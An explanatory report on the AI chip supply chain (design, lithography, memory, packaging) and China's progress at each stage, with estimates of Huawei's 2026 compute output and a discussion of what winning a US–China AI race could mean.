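# China's position in the AI hardware supply chain and whether it could win an AI arms race

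## What goes into AI hardware, and what would winning an AI arms race mean?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised processors, called AI chips, that only a few companies can make well. Most of those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China has the only group of AI developers that rivals America's, but its factories cannot yet make chips as good as the ones American developers use. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to preserve that gap with export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods, technology or services to listed buyers. The controls cover the best AI chips and the machines that make them. China has responded with a national effort to build nearly the whole supply chain at home, the China analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the US Congress in *Competing AI strategies for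 the US and China* (2026).

Politicians in Washington often call this contest a race, and sometimes an arms race. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), traces the language to the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and makes dominance its main goal. Whether chips could decide such a race depends partly on engineering and partly on what counts as winning.

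### From a design to a data centre

The American company Nvidia designed Blackwell, the main AI chip it sold in 2025. Its engineers use specialised software to arrange billions of transistors, which are tiny switches, into arithmetic units that work side by side. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

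Fabrication turns the design into circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch material away or deposit new material, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer. The industry names each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser transistors. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only EUV machines can print the densest patterns in a single exposure. A factory with only DUV machines must split such a pattern across several exposures, which costs more and spoils more chips. Finally, the factory cuts the wafer into small rectangles called logic dies, the parts of the chips that do the arithmetic.

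A logic die sits idle when data doesn't reach it fast enough. To prevent this, memory makers stack several memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds a lot of data right beside the processor. The leading HBM makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Packaging joins the logic and the memory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, this step has become much more important because a single logic die cannot grow much beyond about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a more powerful chip have to put several dies in one package. In Blackwell, two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM sit on an interposer, a slice of silicon whose thousands of fine wires carry data between them.

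The packaged chips then go into servers, the machines that customers install. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates, most Blackwell chips end up in racks of 72, with one general-purpose processor for every two AI chips. Cables and switches let all 72 chips exchange data. A data centre houses, cools and connects the racks and supplies their electricity. It typically draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it.

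Each stage needs the output of the one before, so the scarcest input limits total production. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can get more logic dies than HBM to pair with them, and Epoch AI identifies memory as the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. A stage is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that one state can deny another access to it, and no substitute is quickly available.

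### Compute, and how to count it

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems. To train a model, developers feed it data and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. Pre-training uses very large general datasets, and post-training then refines the model for particular tasks and behaviour. Inference means running the finished model for users.

Most R&D compute spending goes to experiments and other development work rather than the final training run that produces a new model, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Inference is also expensive. Stanford HAI notes that, within months, answering queries can use more energy than training did for a widely used model. A country short of compute may therefore still manage one large training run, but it will run fewer experiments beforehand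 and serve fewer users afterwards.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them means little. Analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e) instead, a unit equal to the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. That chip first shipped in 2022 and was the most widely used AI chip of the next two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the figure as follows:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

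8-bit arithmetic stores each number in eight binary digits, which is coarse but precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total was about 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, having grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

Some analysts start from total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts an H100's score at about 15,800. A chip usually gets the same score at different bit lengths, because it can usually process twice as many numbers when they are half as long. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000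 trillion at 4 bits, so it scores 8,000 either way, about half the H100's score.

These H100e figures are based on theoretical arithmetic speed and ignore memory. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which barely changes its H100e score but can make a large difference in use. Inference begins with prefill, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt and is limited by its arithmetic speed. During the next stage, decode, the chip writes the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. The 950DT, a version of Huawei's chip with faster memory, has half the H100's arithmetic speed but comparable bandwidth, so it should come much closer to an H100 in decode than its score suggests.

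An H100e total also leaves out networking, so it is the same whether the chips work as one fast system or sit in separate buildings. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens of thousands of chips, and they lose time waiting for data from one another. Huawei does well at networking. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in a single high-speed network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. But Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's, and its customers probably get a smaller share of the rated speed.

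The gap between hardware's performance on paper and in practice also changes over time. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6 times in a year, and 8-bit compute only 2.6 times. A tenfold difference in H100e almost certainly reflects a real difference in capacity, but a 30% difference may not.

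### Four meanings of winning

People who talk about winning the AI race can mean at least four things, and they do not always say which.

The most familiar meaning of winning an AI arms race is having the best model first. The lead then lasts only until a rival matches that model, which can be a short time. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers, and disclosed little about its methods. Arbel and Tokson point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

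Winning can also mean gaining the most economically, in productivity, growth and revenue. This depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or armed force. The defence analyst Paul Scharre offers the industrial revolution as a precedent in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, while it rose by 7% in Russia, which lagged. Germany had not invented the steam engine but gained by using it.

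A third possible meaning of winning is military superiority, where AI makes armed forces better at fighting or deterring, whether through cyber operations, intelligence or drones. Good models are not enough for this either. Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy technology slowly, and that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage.

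The most ambitious meaning of winning is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Unlike a lead in models, income or weapons, it would prevent them from catching up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea took hold in US policy circles, along with the belief that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) was close and would arrive suddenly. Together these ideas helped persuade the Biden administration to use chips as a chokepoint. Sceptics doubt that a country could gain such an advantage without war. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military win would require conquering the rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or terrorising it into permanent submission. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by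 Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge AI lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

A country can lead in AI by one measure and trail by another. In April 2026 Chan put China's best models several months or more behind America's, and four US companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI that year. Yet developers were downloading more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing them. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the learned parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. Despite their models' popularity, six top Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page. China added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, while American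 companies were warning of an energy shortage for their data centres. CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* ranks Ukraine first in battlefield adoption, and AI guidance there has raised the success rate of drone strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%.

This split is partly deliberate. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is trying to win with the most capable models, and China with cheap models in wide use. Both strategies could succeed. Kahl and Mitre describe two further contests, one to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure and the other a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries could lose.

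### An arms race or a technology race

"Arms race" has a stricter meaning in security studies than in headlines. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength to increase their military spending abnormally fast, at the same time and because of each other. Wallace regarded growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation as normal, while in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War are classic examples.

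By this test Scharre found no AI arms race in 2021. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition". These shares don't measure how fast military AI spending is growing, but they are so small that AI is unlikely to explain the growth of the defence budget as a whole. Scharre also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. A country that electrifies its factories is not arming itself, even if its arms factories benefit.

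Companies in a commercial technology race seek profit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that the leading AI firms are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. Competitors in a growing market can all do well, and they learn from one another's published work. States in an arms race, by contrast, may spend heavily on weapons without changing the balance between them.

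The US–China contest has elements of both. Private companies pay for most AI development, but a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 refers to "the AI arms race" as though nobody disputed it. Singh (2026) criticises this wording in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. Commercial products also have military uses. Anthropic's Mythos model finds flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers of networks. Wallace's definition misses this, because a state can gain military capability from private investment that never appears in a defence budget. Scharre thinks the rivalry carries risks even without an arms race. Armed forces that automate to keep up with each other's speed could lose control of a war, and a rush to deploy new systems could cut testing short.

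### From chips to a lasting advantage

The argument that hardware will decide the contest is a chain of four inferences:

1. Chips to compute. The country with the best supply of chips will have the most computing power. This weakens if the rival can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make up in numbers what it lacks in quality, or if the leader runs short of electricity.
2. Compute to capability. The country with the most compute will have the best models. Against this stand algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute yields), which rises as methods improve, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
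3. Capability to economic and military power. Better models will make a country richer and its armed forces stronger, provided that firms and soldiers put them to use.
4. Power to a lasting advantage. The leader will pull so far ahead that its rival can neither catch up nor retaliate. The main reason to expect this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The main reasons for doubt are that knowledge leaks and that both countries have nuclear weapons.

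More ambitious victories depend on more of the chain. A lead in chips brings the best model first if the first two inferences hold. Turning that lead into wealth or military superiority also requires the third, and only a decisive strategic advantage requires all four. Later steps also affect earlier ones, since revenue from AI pays for research and more chips. According to JPMorganChase, China's strategy relies mostly on the third step, with its companies offering cheap, good-enough models in the hope that wide adoption will be worth more than a lead at the frontier.

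## Who controls each stage of making an AI chip, and how far has China got?

China has companies at every stage of AI chip production but leads at none, and how far behind it is varies by stage. For example, Chinese factories can buy good etching machines from local suppliers, but nobody in China is known to have made a chip with EUV light. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, concludes that the United States and its partners hold decisive advantages at nearly every stage.

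The Dutch company ASML has the strongest position. It is the only seller of EUV machines, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts its share of immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine, at about 98.7%. HBM comes almost entirely from three suppliers. China's main memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), planned to start producing a recent type of HBM by the end of 2026, but its yield (the proportion of chips that work) was only 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026).

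| Stage | Leading firms | Their share or weight | Best Chinese firm | China's gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | US and allied firms together have a monopoly | Empyrean | Depends on foreign software for advanced chips | Goujon and colleagues |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | Buys about 52% of the world's HBM | Huawei | Three to four years | Epoch AI |
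| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 98.7% of immersion DUV, all of EUV | Aishengna | About 5 immersion machines in 2026, against ASML's usual 130 a year; no usable EUV machine | Tom's Hardware |
| Other fabrication tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Foreign firms have about three quarters of the Chinese tool market | Naura | Fifth-largest toolmaker in the world by 2025 sales | Goujon and colleagues; Tom's Hardware |
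| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 11 times the advanced capacity of SMIC and Huawei | SMIC | Half the transistor density | Goujon and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | About 85% together; Micron (US) has the rest | CXMT | Yield of 20–30%, against about 70% | Goujon and colleagues; Popa |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Packages Nvidia's main AI chips | JCET | Experienced, but unproven at stacking large logic dies | Epoch AI |

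Nvidia's 52% share of HBM purchases is an assumption in an Epoch AI model, and it is only a rough guide to Nvidia's share of AI chips. The fabrication capacity figure compares TSMC's production at nodes below 7 nm with Chinese production at 7 nm, so it understates the difference between what TSMC and Chinese firms can make.

### What turns concentration into power

A large market share at one stage of making a chip gives a government power over a rival only if that stage is a chokepoint and the government can tell the suppliers what to do. ASML's EUV machines meet both conditions. The Dutch government licenses their export, and the US government also has leverage because the machines contain American technology, including light sources from ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego.

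The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funding after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

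Farrell and Newman add that a state also needs laws and agencies that can exploit the hub. The United States has these for chips, and Congress is considering using them more aggressively. The proposed MATCH Act would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing controlled machines that Chinese factories already own. Goujon and colleagues expect that such machines would degrade and eventually fail without service and spare parts. A chokepoint can therefore work on equipment that a country bought years ago. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have begun to prepare by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

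The main objection to using a chokepoint is that it gives the target a reason to develop its own alternative. A Chinese factory that can freely buy the best foreign machine has little reason to try a worse local one. Once it fears losing that access, it buys the local machine anyway, and the local toolmaker gains revenue and production-line experience. The technology news site IO+ (2025) similarly describes the Western blockade as a catalyst for China's EUV project.

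There is good evidence for the objection outside lithography. Goujon and colleagues calculate that sales by China's five largest toolmakers grew by about 36% a year from mid-2024 to early 2026, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China fell by about 3% a year. After the US Commerce Department blacklisted the memory maker YMTC in 2022, the company turned to local suppliers, which have reportedly provided more than half of its tools. By early 2026 YMTC had 13% of the world market for NAND, the type of memory that keeps data when the power is off.

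These figures probably overstate the effect of the controls. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China boomed in 2023 and early 2024, so the later decline is measured from an unusually high level. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry well before October 2022, and it now requires chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. The objection is weakest for lithography, where China has an enormous incentive to replace ASML but still hasn't managed it. YMTC could adapt relatively quickly because its kind of memory depends more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography. Restricting a chokepoint seems to delay China, and the length of the delay depends on how difficult the stage is.

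### How lithography sets the limit

Each layer of a chip starts as a pattern on a mask, a plate that carries the design at several times its final size. The lithography machine shines light through the mask, or reflects light off it if the machine uses EUV, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a small area of the wafer. The machine then moves to the next area. A chemical developer later washes away part of the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and the remaining coating protects the material beneath it from etching.

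Light spreads as it passes through optics, so a pattern that is too fine blurs together. The usual measure of fineness is the half-pitch. In a row of equal lines and gaps, it is the width of one line. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. It can't exceed 1 in air, but an immersion machine has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the quality of the coating and the angle of illumination. Engineers work hard to lower it, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of regular lines. With typical values, the two kinds of machine compare as follows:

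- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.35 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 ≈ 14 nm

Even at the theoretical minimum k1, immersion DUV has a resolution of only about 36 nm. EUV's wavelength is about fourteen times shorter, so it can resolve much finer detail even at a higher k1, which leaves engineers more room for error.

The short wavelength also makes EUV machines very hard to build. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. Producing the light is also difficult. SemiAnalysis' *ASML’s EUV Tools Have A Throughput Problem* describes how ASML's machines fire a carbon dioxide laser at tiny drops of liquid tin, which emit EUV light that mirrors collect. A stronger source exposes wafers faster, and ASML has gone from early sources that produced less than 100 watts to production sources that deliver roughly 600.

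### Reaching 7 nm without EUV

Node names such as "7 nm" no longer give the size of any particular part of a chip. The tightest wires on a typical 7 nm-class chip are spaced around 40 nm apart, centre to centre, which is half the smallest spacing immersion DUV can print in one exposure. The Chinese foundry SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) makes such chips on ASML's DUV machines by multipatterning, which builds one dense pattern from several coarser steps.

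The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and then prints the lines in between. In another version, which needs less precise alignment, the factory prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides, and removes the original lines. Each line leaves behind two thin walls of film, which halves the half-pitch from 40 to 20 nm. Repeating the process takes it to 10 nm in principle, though the factory still needs further exposures to cut the long walls into separate pieces.

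Multipatterning slows production. ASML's current flagship immersion machine can expose up to 330 wafers an hour, so if a layer needs four exposures, the machine can finish that layer on about 80 wafers an hour at best. The extra etching and deposition also occupy other machines, so a factory needs more equipment to produce the same number of wafers.

It also lowers the yield, because each added step can introduce a defect and the separate patterns have to line up almost perfectly. Even ASML's flagship machine has an alignment error of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, which is an eighth of the width of a 20 nm line. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nm was below 50%, while TSMC's was 90%. Even at 50%, SMIC would have to process 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working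 chips. Those reports are from mid-2025, and SMIC may have improved since, but a year later Goujon and colleagues still used 50% as the optimistic case in their forecast for 2027.

Defects affect large AI chips most, because a bigger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially with die area. Epoch AI calculates that a defect density giving a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same calculation gives about 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, since Huawei had obtained many of the older dies from TSMC and now depends much more on SMIC.

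SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. A TSMC die can hold about twice as many transistors as an SMIC die of the same size.

Epoch AI expects this ratio to stay close to two through 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by about 20%, to around 137 million. TSMC aims to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029. SMIC could make denser chips with DUV by adding exposures, but each one would take more time and risk ruining more chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

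Advanced chips can be made without EUV, but they are expensive because yields are low. China values self-sufficiency enough to pay the extra cost, though it has a harder time getting machines that nobody will sell it.

China is much stronger in older chips, which need no EUV and little multipatterning. According to Goujon and colleagues, its share of world production of these chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025. Cars and robots use many of them, and data centres need them to manage power, but they can't replace the logic dies in an AI chip.

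### China's own lithography machines

SMIC's 7 nm production depends on imported ASML machines, so China is trying to replace both kinds of lithography machine, DUV and EUV. It is much closer with DUV. Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*) that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, had started mass production of immersion DUV machines. Aishengna had absorbed teams from the older state toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

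ASML's market value briefly fell by about $44 billion on the news, although the five machines still needed testing. The Chinese design should be able to make 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning, and in theory 5 nm-class ones. But multipatterning depends on the machine's speed and alignment error, and Aishengna has published neither. SMIC had already begun testing Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2025. The Financial Times compared that prototype to a machine ASML introduced in 2008.

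Many critical parts in China's domestic lithography machines come from Japan, and slow progress by local suppliers has limited output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to adopt their machines. Yet the leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the manufacturer can't order these lenses openly, it will be hard to build 20 machines a year, let alone 130.

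China's EUV programme is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that researchers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), they finished it in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines, and the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project had been running in secret for about six years. Huawei coordinates the companies and state research institutes involved, according to StratNews Global, and more than 3,000 researchers reportedly take part.

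The prototype can generate EUV light, but as of August 2026 there was no report that it had exposed a wafer. Tom's Hardware describes two Chinese efforts to build a stronger light source:

- A group under Lin Nan, who worked at ASML until 2021, fires a solid-state laser at a target and turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial machine would need about 5.5%.
- A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology combines a laser with an electrical discharge. It has reached about 100 watts, a sixth of the power of ASML's production sources.

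In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source of its own. It produces 15 watts, and the company says 90% of the source's parts are Chinese, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Other things equal, a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long as a 600-watt one to expose a wafer. Langdao Silex hopes to reach mass production in three to five years. Even if it succeeds, China would still need the mirrors, the wafer stage and a way to make all the parts work together for months without stopping.

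South Korean experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Ahn recalls similar claims about a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago and has yet to hear of its use in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to a domestic motive, since state-funded researchers have to show results and need more money.

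China might still move faster than ASML, which built its first EUV prototype in 2001 but did not see chips from commercial EUV production reach customers until 2019. China knows that the design works, can take apart older machines and has hired people with experience at ASML. Even so, a target of 2028 leaves about two years to get from a light source to working chips, and even then profitable factory production would be a long way off. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the state newspaper Global Times in November 2026 that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

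### The other toolmakers

A chip factory also needs machines to etch, deposit, clean and measure, and China has made its fastest progress in these. China's semiconductor industry association estimates that Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The share exceeded 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. It was 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where the domestic machines were mostly for older chips and packaging. Rhodium puts the domestic share of the whole market lower, with foreign suppliers still holding roughly three quarters.

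Naura is the largest Chinese toolmaker and makes nearly every kind of chipmaking machine except lithography machines, which it has only begun to develop. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion), more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. By the end of 2025 it was selling more in China than either Tokyo Electron or the American company KLA.

SiCarrier, an unlisted Shenzhen company with close ties to Huawei, has grown even more suddenly. It presented about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including machines for etching, deposition and measurement, and by September it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in orders. The US had already put it on its trade blacklist in December 2024. The range of tools it has presented doesn't establish that they perform well in mass production.

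In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of Naura, YMTC and the design software company Empyrean jointly called China's tool sector "small, fragmented, and weak". They wanted the state to consolidate it. Aishengna, which combined two competing lithography teams, may be an early result. Tom's Hardware reports that the state is also directing more of its $47.5 billion chip fund, Big Fund III, towards lithography and design software.

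### Memory

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Goujon and colleagues estimate that its ordinary products are two to three years behind the best, and its share of world DRAM capacity has risen from 10% in 2024 to more than 16%. CXMT has benefited from the AI boom even without selling much HBM. As the three leading memory makers switched factories to HBM, ordinary DRAM became scarce and its price rose, which gave CXMT more money to expand.

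HBM is harder to make because the stacked dies need vertical connections. CXMT has nevertheless moved faster than planned. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT would start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing the next generation, HBM3E, in 2027. By August 2026 it was already making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two months later, it was reported that CXMT would begin full production by the end of the year.

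CXMT started early, but its low yield shows that it hasn't caught up. With 20 to 30% of its output working, it has to start making 2.3 to 3.5 times as many products as SK Hynix for each good one. Small weaknesses compound in stacking, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 97% chance of working, about 69% of the stacks will be good. If the chance is 90%, only 28% will be. CXMT could therefore be fairly close to SK Hynix at each step and still have less than half its yield.

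CXMT would probably not start production at such a low yield in a normal market. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to China's memory shortage and notes that restrictions on imported equipment are holding back expansion. Chinese AI chip designers can no longer legally buy HBM from abroad, so they will accept expensive memory rather than go without. Naura and other Chinese companies are building machines for HBM assembly, according to Tom's Hardware, and these may ease the equipment constraint.

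In September 2026 Epoch AI judged Chinese HBM to be two generations behind the best. Making HBM3E would put China one generation behind, since the leading suppliers have moved to HBM4. China is much further behind in the quantity of HBM it produces, which is still the main limit on Huawei's output.

### Packaging and chip design

Packaging is China's best opportunity to get around its lithography problem. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to China for decades, and JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built large businesses from it. Even if SMIC can't fit more transistors on each die, Huawei can add them by putting more dies in each package. Epoch AI finds that most of the speed gains on Huawei's roadmap to 2028 have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, since transistor density will improve only slightly.

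Nvidia can do the same with better dies. TSMC plans to increase the size of its largest packages from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Larger packages also make each failure more expensive, because one bad connection can waste several good dies and a lot of HBM.

Much of the disadvantage of Huawei's current chips comes from manufacturing. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 6.75 times the 2,000 trillion of Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 has about twice as much logic area, which accounts for a factor of roughly two. The remaining factor of a little over three comes from transistor density, power and design. Better design could not make up for a smaller area of less dense silicon.

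Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of 5–7 nm-class logic transistors in the same area. Hybrid bonding connects the layers by joining copper pads directly instead of with tiny balls of solder, which allows many more connections. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its memory, but logic is harder because it produces far more heat and tolerates fewer defects.

China can still import most of the machines for this. Export controls cover some of the deposition tools for the vertical connections, but not the main bonding and alignment tools. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond single dies to a wafer, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

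Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. It reports that folding raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone processor by 54% and cut its power use by 41%. The first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation is due two years earlier, in 2028. It should also have stacked logic and will use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process.

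## How much AI computing power can China produce itself?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to a model that Epoch AI published in September. Together, they will have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the model's uncertainty ranges, that figure reaches only 6%.

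Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip has about 0.6 H100e of computing power, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies add little, since Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI compute at about 80%, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100e. The comparison with Nvidia leaves out Google and other American companies that design their own AI chips.

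McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar result in late 2025. He deliberately favoured Huawei by assuming it would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was arguing against looser export controls, but assuming high output from Huawei made his argument harder to support.

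### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI got its figure of 1.5 million chips by adding up the memory Huawei could obtain. The H100e figures below are approximate and come from the model's chip ratings.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100e | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
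| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only about 14% of this compute comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The stockpile of foreign HBM dates from December 2024, when the US government announced controls on HBM and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month and puts the whole stockpile at 13 million. Each 910C carries eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains during 2026.

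Huawei could have built more chips in 2025 if it had had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips. They also noted that in trade talks with Washington, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

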